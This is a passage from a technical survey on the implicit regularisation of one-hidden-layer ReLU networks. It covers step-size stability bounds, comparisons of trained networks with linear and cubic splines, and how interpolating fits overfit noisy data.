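The remaining factor, p² |m − β| √(1 + m²), has two possible values, depending on which side of β the unit is active. The weight g(β) is the smaller of the two, and it is zero outside the range of the data.

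### Why bends in the middle count most

A unit with its breakpoint in the middle of the data is active at about half the points, whichever way it faces. Changing its weights moves all those outputs together, so the loss has high curvature in those weights. A unit with its breakpoint near the edge can face outwards and affect only one or two outputs. If the breakpoint is beyond the last data point, a unit facing outwards affects no outputs, so the loss doesn't restrict it.

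The weight g falls quickly towards the edges. For many points spread evenly from −1 to 1, g is about 0.140 at x = 0, 0.020 at x = 0.5 and 0.0013 at x = 0.8. A slope change at the centre therefore counts about a hundred times as much as the same change at x = 0.8.

Like the penalty on biases, g depends on where the origin is, because of the factor √(1 + m²). The farther the data lie from the origin, the more a small change in an input weight alters the outputs. Moving the data away from the origin therefore tightens the bound without changing the shape of any curve.

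### Which curves through the valley points survive

In the valley example, with inputs at ±0.5 and ±1.5, a unit with its breakpoint at x = 0 is active at two points. So p = ½, m = ±1, and

g(0) = ¼ × 1 × √2 ≈ 0.354.

The single-corner curve 2|x| − 1 changes slope by 4 at x = 0, so its weighted total variation is about 1.41. It can be stable only if 1/η − ½ is at least 1.41, which requires a step size η of at most about 0.52.

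Between −0.5 and 0.5, g(x) is 0.354 × (1 − |x|), which falls to 0.177 as x approaches either data point. Just beyond x = 0.5, g drops abruptly to 0.113, because a unit there can be active at one data point instead of two. It then falls linearly to zero at x = 1.5. The table gives the limits for five curves. The limit for the cubic spline applies to a wide network that follows the spline closely.

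| Curve | Total variation of the slope | Weighted by g | Largest step size the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single corner at x = 0 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| Natural cubic spline | 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Corners just inside ±0.5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Corners just outside ±0.5 | just over 4 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Corners at ±1.4 | 40 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

For minimum-norm interpolants, the bound limits how far the curve can dip in the middle. Any convex curve that joins the two outer lines between −0.5 and 0.5 has a weighted total variation of 0.707 × (1 − f(0)), however it distributes its bending. The dip below zero can therefore be at most 0.65 for a step size of 0.6, 0.31 for 0.7 and 0.06 for 0.8. Weight decay alone penalises all these curves equally. Penalising the biases as well selects the curve with the deepest dip, which large steps exclude.

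The last row of the table shows that the bound barely restricts the curve near the edges of the data. The curve in that row is flat from −1.4 to 1.4 and then rises with slope 20 to reach the outer points. Its total variation is ten times the minimum, but the bound restricts it no more than the curve with corners just outside ±0.5. In both curves, each unit is active at only one data point, so the loss depends on the ramp's height at that point, not on where the ramp starts. A larger step size therefore forces a smoother curve only in the middle of the data.

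Above a step size of about 1.05, no interpolant of these points satisfies the bound. At those step sizes, gradient descent can't settle on an exact fit unless some breakpoints lie on data points, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### A necessary condition, not a sufficient one

A curve that satisfies the bound may still be unstable, because the proof considers only the average gradient and the true sharpness can be higher. For networks with two hidden units, one on each side, we can calculate the sharpness of the flattest choice of weights directly. The single-corner curve is stable up to a step size of about 0.48, compared with the 0.52 that the bound allows. With corners just inside ±0.5, the limit is about 0.73 instead of 0.83, and with corners just outside, it is about 0.82 instead of 1.05.

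Gradient descent could stay at a stable minimum, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it or tend toward the smoothest of the stable curves. With a step size of 0.01, the bound is 99.5, and all five curves in the table satisfy it easily.

For the same reason, the theorem adds little in the lazy regime. Under the standard scaling, the step size for a network of width H must shrink in proportion to 1/H, so the bound grows in proportion to H. The cubic spline results for very wide networks are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they come from the starting weights, not the step size.

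### Breakpoints that lie on data points

The linear spline has its corners exactly at data points, where the proof doesn't work. A tiny change in the weights can switch a unit on or off at such a point, so the Hessian differs on either side of the switch. This gap matters because very smooth interpolants tend to have their breakpoints at data points, as Mulayoff and colleagues note.

Their second theorem covers this case for minima with a stronger kind of stability, in which gradient descent never moves farther from the minimum than its initial small distance. (For stochastic gradient descent, the condition applies to the average distance.) The bound becomes

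∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + Δ,

where Δ grows with the size of the weights and with the number of units beyond those the curve needs, relative to the number of data points. It becomes negligible when there are many data points and few spare units, the opposite of heavy overparameterisation. For the linear spline through the valley points, Δ is more than 4.6 even with only two units, while the weighted total variation is only 0.45. The second theorem therefore excludes almost nothing in this example.

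The same paper shows that gradient descent stays near a minimum if the sharpness there is at most 2/η for every combination of units switched on or off at the data points. A suitably scaled two-unit network for the linear spline meets this condition up to a step size of about 0.73. Between 0.52 and 0.73, gradient descent can therefore stay at the linear spline but not at 2|x| − 1.

### Tripling the step size near a minimum

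Mulayoff and colleagues tested whether the step size affects the curve in practice. They trained a network of 80 units on ten random points with a step size of 0.0001, then repeated the run from the same initial weights but tripled the step size when the loss first fell below 0.1. The loss rose abruptly, then fell again, and training ended at a different minimum. Both runs reached a loss of at most 10⁻⁸, so both curves fitted the data almost exactly. The run with the larger steps produced a smoother curve, especially where g was large.

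This experiment isolates the step size well because the two runs were identical until the change. A theory based only on the initial weights would give no reason to expect two different curves.

In a larger experiment, the group trained 80-unit networks on another ten points with 200 step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.5. They started every run from the same weights and raised the step size gradually to its final value over the first 500,000 steps. They analysed 183 of the runs, leaving out 15 that did not reach an exact fit and two that converged before the step size reached its final value. The curves became smoother as the step size grew, mainly in the middle of the data. One large-step curve was flat at the centre but bent strongly outside the range of the data, which the theory allows.

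In these runs the sharpness of the final minimum was almost exactly 2/η, the limit for stable gradient descent with step size η. Researchers call this common pattern the edge of stability. When training ends there, a slightly larger step size makes the old minimum unstable and forces the network to a flatter one.

Training doesn't always end at that edge. When Mulayoff and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights, networks with large initial weights reached flatter minima and smoother curves as the step size increased. With moderate initial weights, all step sizes below a threshold led to the same minimum, which was flat enough to be stable at all of them. Larger steps produced a smoother curve only above the threshold. So a larger step size rules out some curves, but it changes the result only if it rules out the curve that training would otherwise have found.

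### When the outputs are noisy

The theorem assumes an exact fit, which is often undesirable for noisy data. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. When the errors are not zero, the Hessian has an extra term, which is the average over the data points of the error times the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the parameters.

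This extra part turns out to be easy to bound. In a ReLU network, the only non-zero second derivatives pair an active unit's output weight with its own input weight or bias. They equal x and 1, so they don't grow with the weights, and adding units doesn't increase their overall effect. If all the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, the bound becomes

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max √(2L),

with x_max replaced by 1 if it is smaller. Here √(2L) is the root-mean-square training error. For inputs between −1 and 1 and typical errors of 0.5, the noise therefore raises the bound by only 0.5.

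The result applies wherever the loss is twice differentiable and the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if the network has not reached a minimum. During training, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around that value. With a small allowance for these fluctuations, the bound also covers networks whose weights are still changing.

### Fitting the noise needs tiny steps

Qiao and colleagues then showed that gradient descent with an ordinary step size can't fit noisy data exactly. They considered n evenly spaced inputs with a true function of zero, so the outputs are pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With high probability, every interpolant has a weighted total variation of at least order σn². A stable interpolant therefore requires a step size of order 1/(σn²) or smaller, however many units the network has.

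The n² comes from adding up the changes in slope. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, but their outputs typically differ by about σ, so the slopes between them are of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at each of about n points, so the total change is of order σn². Doubling the number of data points therefore divides the largest usable step size by about four.

For smooth data without noise, the total variation of the linear spline levels off as the points become denser, so there is no comparable limit. Large steps may therefore allow an exact fit to a simple pattern but not to the noise around it.

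### How fast the error shrinks

A bound on the total variation of the slope limits how many different curves a network can learn, and this limits how well it can fit noise. Qiao and colleagues used this to bound the mean squared difference between the learned curve and the true function f₀ at the data inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

(σ²/n)^(4/5) × (x_max/η + σx_max²)^(2/5),

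where n counts only the data points inside a chosen interval. The theorem has several conditions:

- The interval must lie where g is above some positive constant, which excludes the edges of the data. For evenly distributed inputs, it can be the middle two thirds.
- The sharpness must be at most 2/η, and no breakpoint may lie on a data point.
- The network must fit the noisy data at least as well as f₀ does, both over the whole data set and within the interval.
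- The network's weights must stay below a fixed bound, and the size of f₀ and the total variation of its slope must be within limits that depend on the step size and the noise.

Apart from the logarithmic factors, n^(−4/5) is the best rate any method can achieve for functions whose slope has bounded total variation. With ten times as much data, the error falls by a factor of about 6.3. Methods whose curve depends linearly on the outputs, including wide networks in the lazy regime, can't achieve this rate for every such function. (The paper gives n^(−2/3) as the limit for linear methods, but the classical result for this class of functions is n^(−3/4).) Their error falls more slowly because they can't concentrate their bending where the true function has a corner.

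The theorem depends heavily on the condition on the fit. Qiao and colleagues don't prove that gradient descent satisfies this condition, although it did in their experiments. The condition also means that the theorem doesn't imply larger steps are always better. The error bound shrinks as η grows, but if the steps are too large, no stable curve can bend as much as f₀ does, and the network can no longer fit the data well enough to meet the condition.

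Another of their theorems requires neither the condition on the fit nor any assumption about a true function. If the outputs and the network are bounded, the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5) within such an interval. This rules out overfitting there but not underfitting, because a network that outputs a constant could satisfy the bound and still miss the pattern entirely.

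### Thirty points around a tent

In their simulations, Qiao and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. The true function was a tent that rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained networks of 100 units with many step sizes.

The noise makes an exact fit jagged. The true function has a total variation of 4, while a curve through all 30 noisy points typically needs about 800. By a rough calculation with g, such a curve can be stable only for step sizes below about 0.07.

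The network learned a simple curve with few straight pieces when the step size was 0.4, and a more complex curve that followed the noise when it was 0.01. Stopping the larger-step run earlier is unlikely to explain the difference, because the number of steps times the step size was about 10,000 in both runs (about 25,000 steps at 0.4 and 1,000,000 at 0.01).

As the step size increased, the error relative to the true function first fell and then rose. Networks trained with small steps overfitted the noise, and very large steps made the curve too simple. Choosing the step size therefore had much the same effect as choosing the strength of an explicit smoothness penalty.

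The sharpness stayed close to 2/η across the step sizes, and the ordinary total variation of the slope stayed below the theorem's bound on the weighted version. The theorem alone doesn't explain such simple curves, because at a step size of 0.4 and a typical error of 0.5, it would allow a single corner at the centre with a slope change of about 37, roughly nine times that of the true tent.

The breakpoints help explain the simplicity. With large steps, most ended up outside the range of the data, one beyond x = −800. Others clustered, so many units computed the same function on the data. These networks were clearly outside the lazy regime. No breakpoint lay exactly on a data point, even with a step size of 0.01, so the theorem's differentiability condition held in these runs.

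### Flatness under the logistic loss

For classification, flatness gives a much weaker guarantee of smoothness. The logistic loss on a point with label y = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Its second derivative with respect to f(x) is ¼ when f(x) = 0, but only about 0.00005 when f(x) = ±10. The loss can therefore become flatter as |f(x)| grows, even if the curve gets no smoother.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that flatness alone cannot guarantee a smooth fit under logistic loss. For n evenly spaced inputs with any labels, they constructed networks that classify every point correctly with |f(xⱼ)| = γ. The sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which approaches zero as γ grows because the slopes grow only in proportion to γ while the curvature of the loss falls exponentially. So for any step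 size, some network that fits even random labels is flat enough for gradient descent to be stable there.

Using only the uncertain points, where |f(xⱼ)| is below some threshold, recovers a smoothness bound. Its weight has the same form as g but depends only on those points, so the bound restricts the curve only between the leftmost and rightmost of them. The bound loosens quickly as the threshold rises, and it is not useful if the network is confident everywhere.

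Qiao and Wang also proved a near-optimal rate of n^(−2/5) for the excess risk (the expected loss above that of the true function) within the region where the true labels are uncertain. But they had to assume that the excess risk over the whole data set already shrinks to zero, however slowly. Flatness therefore improves the rate for a network that already generalises, but another assumption is needed to rule out confident networks that overfit, such as that the weights grow slowly enough.

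In the experiments, gradient descent did not usually find the overfitting solutions when there were many data points. With 80 to 400 points and 400 units, large steps led to simpler curves and small steps led to overfitting, much as in regression. But with only ten points and random labels, a network of 20 units trained with a step size of 1 fitted every label. Its sharpness fell towards zero instead of hovering around 2/η = 2, so the step size no longer restricted the curve.

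An exact analysis of a smaller example shows how the step size can even have the opposite effect. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. Their network has two mirror-image hidden units with fixed output weights, and an output bias. As long as each outer point continues to activate exactly one unit, gradient descent with a constant step size η approaches

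f(x) = (2|x| − 1) log(ηt) + (1 − |x|) log 3

between −1 and 1 after t steps. A step size of at most half the initial |w| is enough to keep the network in this regime, and it can exceed the usual stability limit at the start.

The limiting shape is 2|x| − 1 for every such step size. Larger steps only make the network grow faster. After 10,000 steps, the formula gives a slope change at x = 0 of about 25 for η = 0.1 and about 35 for η = 1, so the larger step size produces the sharper corner.

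## How closely do trained networks match the predicted splines?

Several groups have trained small networks and compared the fitted curves with those that theory predicts. The lazy regime allows the strictest test, because in that regime the weighted roughness penalty determines the whole curve before training starts.

### Five points and more units

Jin and Montúfar ran this test on the points (−2, 1.5), (−1, 0.5), (0, 1.5), (1, 0.5) and (2, 1.5). Each network started as the zero function, and gradient descent trained all its weights until the loss changed by no more than 10⁻⁸ per step. The initial input weights were drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and the biases from [−2, 2]. This makes the penalty constant over the range of the data, so the predicted curve is the natural cubic spline. The error was the largest vertical distance between the trained curve and the predicted one.

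As the theorem predicts, this error fell in proportion to 1/√H for H hidden units, a rate at which going from 20 to 1,280 units makes the error eight times smaller. The runs also supported two other parts of the theory. The step size had to shrink in proportion to 1/H. And when the group trained all the weights in one run and only the output weights in another, starting from the same initial weights, the gap between the two resulting curves shrank in proportion to H^(−3/2), which is faster than the theory requires.

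Maennel and colleagues used the same zigzag, shifted down by half a unit, and usually got the linear spline when the initial weights were small. The two splines through these points are up to 0.27 apart, so the results are clearly different, and the shape of the data can't explain the difference.

A match with the natural cubic spline alone would be weak evidence for the exact penalty, because different penalties can give nearly the same curve. For the valley points, making the penalty 16 times as strong at x = 2 as at x = 0 moved the curve's lowest point only from −0.30 to −0.31. Jin and Montúfar got stronger evidence by changing the initial distribution. Gaussian weights lead to a different predicted curve, and the trained networks approached it in experiments repeated five times at each width. A general preference for smooth curves would not explain this particular change.

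The experiments don't test the theorem's prediction that trained networks keep the shape of a non-zero start, because every network started as the zero function. The theorem also requires subtracting a straight line from the outputs before training, but the group trained on the original outputs. The error should therefore stop shrinking at some width, as it did beyond 1,280 units when they added the line 10x + 10 to the data. In the first experiment, the remaining error was apparently too small to see because the outputs were small.

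### From fixed to moving breakpoints

Williams and colleagues fitted ten points from a square wave, which jumps between two levels. A natural cubic spline overshoots at the jumps and a linear spline does not, so the two are easy to tell apart by eye. As the number of units grew, the trained curve approached the cubic spline. But the group trained only the output weights, so the breakpoints couldn't move. The experiment therefore shows how well many fixed ramps can approximate the spline, but it doesn't test whether breakpoints stay in place when they are free to move. They reported this result as pictures, without measuring the error.

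They then varied δ = v² − w² − b², the balance between a unit's output weight and its hidden weights, while fitting a sinusoid for 10,000 passes through the data. When δ was very negative, the curve was smooth, and as δ increased, breakpoints gathered at the data points. In another run, they rescaled the weights without changing the initial function and got a very different fit, which is good evidence that the balance matters.

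Changing the width had a similar effect. With PyTorch's default initialisation, Williams and colleagues fitted 20 samples of a sine wave using 20, 200 and 2,000 units, and the smallest network adapted most to the data. They attribute this to a larger δ in small networks. However, with the ranges they give for the initial weights, the average δ is about −0.67 at all three widths. A more likely reason is that each unit in a small network has to contribute more to the fit, so its breakpoint moves farther.

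### Five scales and two splines

In their 2020 preprint, Sahs and colleagues measured how far trained networks were from both splines. They trained networks of 1,000 units on 21 evenly spaced inputs from −2 to 2, with random outputs between −2 and 2. Extra points at x = −3 and x = 3 kept the slopes at the ends from varying freely. The output weights started at zero and the input weights at ±1, with the breakpoints evenly spaced. Before training, they multiplied the input weights and biases by a scale α. This doesn't change the initial function, but a large α makes the breakpoints harder to move. They repeated the experiment with standard He initialisation.

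The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the trained curve and each spline, averaged over five random seeds.

| Scale α | Even breakpoints: distance from linear spline | Even breakpoints: distance from cubic spline | He: distance from linear spline | He: distance from cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.282 | 0.233 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
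| 10 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0.212 | 0.083 |

Whether these distances are small depends on how far apart the splines are. If the seeds gave the same data at every scale, the distances in the table imply a gap of 0.16 to 0.21 between the splines. A distance of 0.05 is therefore a close match, and 0.075 is a reasonable one. With evenly spaced breakpoints, the networks matched the linear spline at scale 3 and the cubic spline at scales 10 and 100.

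At scale 0.1, the trained curve was farther from each spline than the two splines were from each other. So making the breakpoints more mobile doesn't simply bring the curve closer to the linear spline. The table's caption describes the networks as trained to nearly zero loss, but the text describes the smallest scale as underfitting, so this curve may not have interpolated the data. In the 2022 version of the paper, Sahs and colleagues make the more modest claim that the fit at small scales is more like a linear spline than a cubic one.

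The match with the linear spline also depends on a well-chosen scale. Only one of the five scales tested produced a match, and none did with He initialisation. At scale 10, the He networks were about equally far from both splines, although the text reports excellent agreement with the linear spline there.

The poorer match under He initialisation doesn't contradict the lazy theory. He initialisation concentrates the breakpoints near the origin, and the network's initial function isn't flat, so the theory predicts a different curve from the natural cubic spline. Sahs and colleagues did not compare the networks with that curve. In a smaller task, the He network at scale 100 couldn't bring the training loss close to zero because its breakpoints were nearly fixed and too few of them lay between the data points.

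### How Adam may have shifted the result

Sahs and colleagues trained the networks in the table with Adam, which probably affected the scale at which the linear spline appeared. Under gradient descent, a unit's input weight and bias move slowly when its output weight is small. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so all three can move about equally far.

By a rough estimate, following the cubic spline through these data requires a slope change of about 1 per unit. At scale 3, the output weight has to grow to about 0.3. If Adam also moves the bias by 0.3, the breakpoint shifts by 0.1, which is half the distance between data points. Gradient flow would shift it by about 0.01 or less. At scale 10, the estimate for Adam also drops to 0.01, which fits the switch to the cubic spline in the table. Plain gradient descent might therefore produce the linear spline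 only at a smaller scale.

Adam may also help explain the poor match at scale 1. The step size at that scale and above was 0.000006, and Adam typically moves a weight by at most about one step size per update. If each of the 50,000 passes through the data was a single update, no weight could move much more than 0.3 in total. At scale 1, the output weights would need to reach about 1 to follow the cubic spline, so training may have stopped too early.

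The close match with the cubic spline at scales 10 and 100 is harder to interpret under Adam. The theorem relies on gradient descent ending at the interpolating weights nearest the start, and Adam generally doesn't end there. But units with neighbouring breakpoints receive nearly the same gradients, so Adam moves them by nearly the same amount, and the bending still spreads over many units. This could produce a curve close to the cubic spline even if training never minimised roughness. (Part of the remaining distance of 0.05 may come from the reference curve. Sahs and colleagues computed it with a routine for smoothing splines, which don't always pass exactly through the data.)

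### What a match with the linear spline can reveal

The match at scale 3 is also ambiguous evidence about the penalty. By Hanin's rule, a minimum-norm interpolant can differ from the linear spline only in a gap where the data bend the same way at both ends. For random outputs like these at evenly spaced inputs, a gap has a 5/18 chance of being like this, or about 28%. So in about 14 of the 20 gaps between −2 and 2, every minimum-norm interpolant is a straight line. In those gaps, we can't tell whether training kept the weights small or breakpoints gathered at the data points for some other reason.

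Only the remaining five or six gaps can distinguish these explanations, but the reported averages cover the whole range. At scale 3, the root-mean-square distance from the linear spline is 0.075 and the mean absolute distance is 0.030, a large enough difference that the mismatch must be concentrated in a few places. These could be the gaps where minimum-norm interpolants can differ, or corners that the network rounds off.

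Measuring the penalty itself would be more informative than measuring the distance from one curve. Savarese and colleagues did this for networks trained with an explicit penalty, and found that networks with 20 and 100 units learned different curves with the same minimum norm. Another option is to use problems whose minimum-norm interpolant is already known, which Park and Pelakh (2023) propose in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* as a benchmark for common optimisers, with and without explicit regularisation. They are particularly interested in what networks do between and beyond the regions that contain data.

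### Roughness in a gap between data points

Sahs and colleagues trained networks on data with a gap and found that the roughness of the fit inside the gap fell with network width and rose with the variance of the initial weights. They saw the same trends for two target functions, one that could be joined across the gap by a gentle bend and one that needed a sharper turn. They trained four networks for each setting.

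The effect of width is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group measures roughness as the sum of squared slope changes. Doubling the number of units that produce the same smooth curve halves that sum, so the measured roughness would fall with width even if the curve inside the gap stayed the same.

The effect of the initial variance is more convincing, as long as the width stays fixed. It agrees with the experiment that started from a spiky function, where training left much of the initial roughness in place.

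### Straight lines between images

*Implicit Regularization in Over-parameterized Neural Networks* makes a similar-sounding claim, but about image classifiers with thousands of inputs. Kubo, Banno and colleagues (2019) gradually blended one image into another, which traces a straight path through the input space. Along this path, each output of a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of one variable. The researchers tested fully connected networks and two kinds of deep image network (VGG and ResNet) on three standard image collections, and concluded that the outputs change almost linearly between the two images.

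Most of this straightness is present before training. For a random network with one hidden layer, their theory predicts that the slope typically varies by about 1/√d for d inputs, whatever the width. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, that is only a few hundredths. The variation remained small during training with stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum.

The path between two images also crosses many breakpoints, typically about half the number of hidden units. The output looks almost straight because the slope changes are tiny and partly cancel. In the adaptive regime's linear spline, by contrast, the curve is straight between data points because the breakpoints have gathered at the data. So the result for images doesn't support the claim that training minimises total variation.

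One of the measures Kubo and colleagues use can't detect the curvature of a parabola. It compares the slope along the path with a slope that changes steadily from its initial to its final value. A parabola's slope changes in exactly this way, so it would score zero even if it were far from straight. Their other measure, which does detect a parabola, compares the output halfway along the path with the average of the outputs at the two ends. During training, this deviation became smaller than the network's average margin in favor of the correct label for the two images. Keeping the deviation below that margin is useful for classification, but it is a much looser standard than matching a spline.

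### Other optimisers

Most of the theorems concern gradient descent or gradient flow, but people often train networks with Adam, which can give a different result. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares gradient descent and Adam on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to separate two classes of points drawn from Gaussian clusters. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one that was closer to the best possible boundary and more accurate on new data. A bias towards simple functions under gradient descent may therefore be weaker under Adam, though this classification experiment doesn't show which interpolant Adam selects in regression.

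Sahs and colleagues compared optimisers by how many straight pieces a network needed to fit a one-dimensional quadratic. An algorithm that finds the best piecewise linear fit brought the error close to zero with about 100 pieces. The three gradient-based methods all needed far more. Adam did best, followed by stochastic gradient descent with batch normalisation (which rescales the units' activity during training), then plain gradient descent. Trained networks therefore use their breakpoints inefficiently, even when the final curve is close to a spline.

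Later experiments on breakpoint clustering often add other influences on the curve. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a network with two inputs and 1,000 units, trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. The hidden weights and biases lined up along a few directions, and the fitted surface had only a few creases. This resembles the clustering that Williams and colleagues saw in one dimension, but because training included an explicit weight penalty, the result cannot be attributed to the optimiser alone.

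## Do smooth interpolants predict well when the data are noisy?

A network can match a spline closely and still predict badly at new inputs. Most reasonably smooth interpolants predict well if the outputs are exact. But if the outputs contain noise, an interpolant has to fit the noise too, so even a curve with a small norm and low roughness won't get close to the true function, however many data points there are.

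### When the outputs are exact

Suppose the data are exact values of a function at the inputs 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, and the function's slope never exceeds L in absolute value. Hanin proved that every minimum-norm interpolant then stays within 2L/m of the function everywhere between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that a minimum-norm interpolant is never steeper than the steepest segment joining neighbouring data points. No segment is steeper than L, so neither is the interpolant. Every input is at most 1/m from a data point, where the two curves agree. Each curve changes by at most L/m over that distance, so the two differ by at most 2L/m.

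No method can do much better. If all the outputs are zero, the function's value at x = 0 could still be L/m or −L/m, so any prediction there can be wrong by at least L/m. For random inputs, the bound becomes a constant times L log(m)/m, because the largest gap between data points is wider.

This result doesn't show that a small norm causes the good predictions, because any interpolant whose slope stays within a fixed multiple of L has an error of the same order.

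When the data are noisy, L no longer bounds the slope. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the segments between neighbouring points have slopes of order σm, as in the argument about step sizes. Replacing L with σm gives a bound of order σ, which doesn't shrink as the data become denser.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Suppose the true function is zero and a linear spline interpolates outputs that are independent noise with variance σ². The spline equals (1 − t)ε₁ + tε₂ at a fraction t of the way between neighboring data points with outputs ε₁ and ε₂. Its expected squared error there is ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages ⅔σ² over the gap. Adding data points narrows the gaps but does not reduce this average error.

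Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, sort overfitting into three types that Mallinar and colleagues proposed a year earlier. The type depends on what happens to the excess error, the error beyond that of the true function, as the amount of data grows. Overfitting is benign if the excess error shrinks to zero, tempered if it levels off at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, if the predictions become no better than guesses.

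The linear spline is tempered, and so is the natural cubic spline when the inputs are evenly spaced. In that case, a similar calculation gives the cubic spline an excess error of about 0.87σ², so the smoother curve predicts slightly worse by this measure.

### How close neighbours create tall spikes

Joshi and colleagues draw inputs uniformly at random from 0 to 1, add noise to the outputs of a function with bounded slope, and fit the data with the minimum-norm interpolant, with the hidden biases penalised. Where neighbouring data points bend the same way, this interpolant overshoots the linear spline so that it has one fewer corner.

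The valley example shows how large the overshoot can get. We keep the two middle points at (±0.5, 0) and the outer points' outputs at 2, but move one or both outer points horizontally to within 0.01 of their neighbours. The table gives each curve's lowest value between the two middle points.

| Outer points | Linear spline | Minimum norm, biases penalised | Natural cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|
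| x = −1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.3 |
| x = −0.51 and 1.5 | 0 | −2 | −34 |
| x = −0.51 and 0.51 | 0 | −100 | −50 |

Two close points with different outputs determine a very steep line, here with a slope of 200 in size. The linear spline follows this line only across the gap of 0.01 and then turns at the data point, so its values always lie between the outputs of neighbouring points. The minimum-norm interpolant with penalised biases has one corner in the middle gap instead of one at each end. It therefore stays on the steep line beyond the data point until it meets the line coming from the other side. If the middle gap has width ℓ, the gaps on either side have widths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and the outer outputs both differ by r from the two equal inner ones, the spike has height

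r × ℓ / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂).

A tall spike therefore needs a narrow gap on both sides. When the inputs are random, the chance that a given gap is less than 1/t of the average width is about 1/t, so the chance that two particular gaps both are is about 1/t². Spikes taller than about t, measured in units of the noise, are therefore about that rare. If we take this as the exact probability for t above 1, the heights have density 2t⁻³, and the average of the height raised to the power p is

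∫ tᵖ × 2t⁻³ dt = 2/(2 − p), with t running from 1 to infinity.

This is finite if p is below 2 and infinite otherwise. Joshi and colleagues proved theorems with the same threshold, measuring error as the average of the absolute error raised to the power p. For 1 ≤ p < 2, the interpolant's error is very likely to be at most a constant times 1/(2 − p) times the error of the true function. This range includes ordinary absolute error (p = 1), so overfitting is tempered under that measure. For p ≥ 2, which includes squared error, they proved that with Gaussian noise the error eventually exceeds any limit, so overfitting is catastrophic.

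By the same rough count, the tallest spike among n data points has a height of order √n, but the squared error grows only about as fast as log n. Going from a thousand points to a million would roughly double the squared error.

The spacing of the inputs matters as much as the noise. Joshi and colleagues proved that overfitting is tempered for every p on an evenly spaced grid, because neighbouring gaps are equal and the spikes can't grow tall. Many of the experiments in the previous sections used evenly spaced inputs, so they don't show the tall spikes that uneven spacing can cause.

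How the error is averaged also matters. To the left of the first data point, the interpolant continues along the line through the first two points, which is extremely steep if the points are very close together. This is rare, but it makes the average error over all possible training sets infinite, even for absolute error.

Whether the overfitting is catastrophic also depends on whether the biases are penalized. If they aren't, the linear spline has the same norm as the curve with the spikes, and its overfitting is tempered under squared error. So minimum norm alone doesn't determine how badly a network overfits.

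The cubic spline, which very wide networks can learn in the lazy regime, is more fragile in that a single close pair of points is enough to produce a deep dip, as the middle row of the table shows. Turning quickly after a steep stretch would add too much roughness, so the curve turns slowly and overshoots. As a rough estimate rather than a proven result, the chance of a spike taller than t should then fall only as 1/t, and with random inputs even the absolute error would keep growing with the amount of data.

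### Noisy labels and the number of inputs

In classification only the sign of the output counts, so a tall spike causes no more errors than a short one of the same width. Kornowski and colleagues studied a simple case in which the correct label is always +1 but each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. Their networks match the sign of every training label, including the flipped ones. Once gradient flow on the logistic loss reaches this stage, it moves towards a stationary point of a norm minimisation problem in which the output at each training point must have the same sign as its label and an absolute value of at least 1.

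With one input, overfitting is tempered. For large data sets, the share of new inputs that such a network misclassifies lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p. If the stationary point is a local minimum, the share is proportional to p. The output then rises in a straight line from −1 at an isolated flipped point to +1 at each neighbouring point, so it crosses zero halfway. The network therefore misclassifies inputs in about half of the gap on either side of the flipped point, much as it would if it gave every new input the label of the nearest training point.

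Overfitting becomes benign when the input dimension is high. If the training inputs lie on a sphere, the dimension exceeds roughly the square of the number of training inputs, and p is below some constant, then any such stationary point with a norm close enough to the minimum misclassifies almost no new inputs. A new input is nearly orthogonal to every training input, so the weights that fit the flipped labels hardly affect its output, and the biases keep that output positive.

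In experiments with 500 and 2,000 training points, Kornowski and colleagues found a gradual transition between the two cases as the number of inputs grew. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference. A result about one-dimensional curves can therefore be too pessimistic for data with many inputs, although this evidence comes from classification, where overfitting does less harm.

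### Stopping before the network fits the noise

A network that doesn't fit the noise avoids these problems. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares stopping early with training to the end for very wide networks with one input. The networks use the neural tangent kernel parametrisation and start as the zero function, and all their weights are trained.

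If the true function has a bounded norm in the tangent kernel's function space, stopping gradient flow at a time proportional to n^(2/3), where n is the number of data points, gives an excess error of order n^(−2/3). Ten times as much data therefore reduces the excess error by a factor of about 4.6. No method achieves a better rate for all such functions. Like a smoothing spline, early stopping works here by fitting the data less closely to avoid following the noise.

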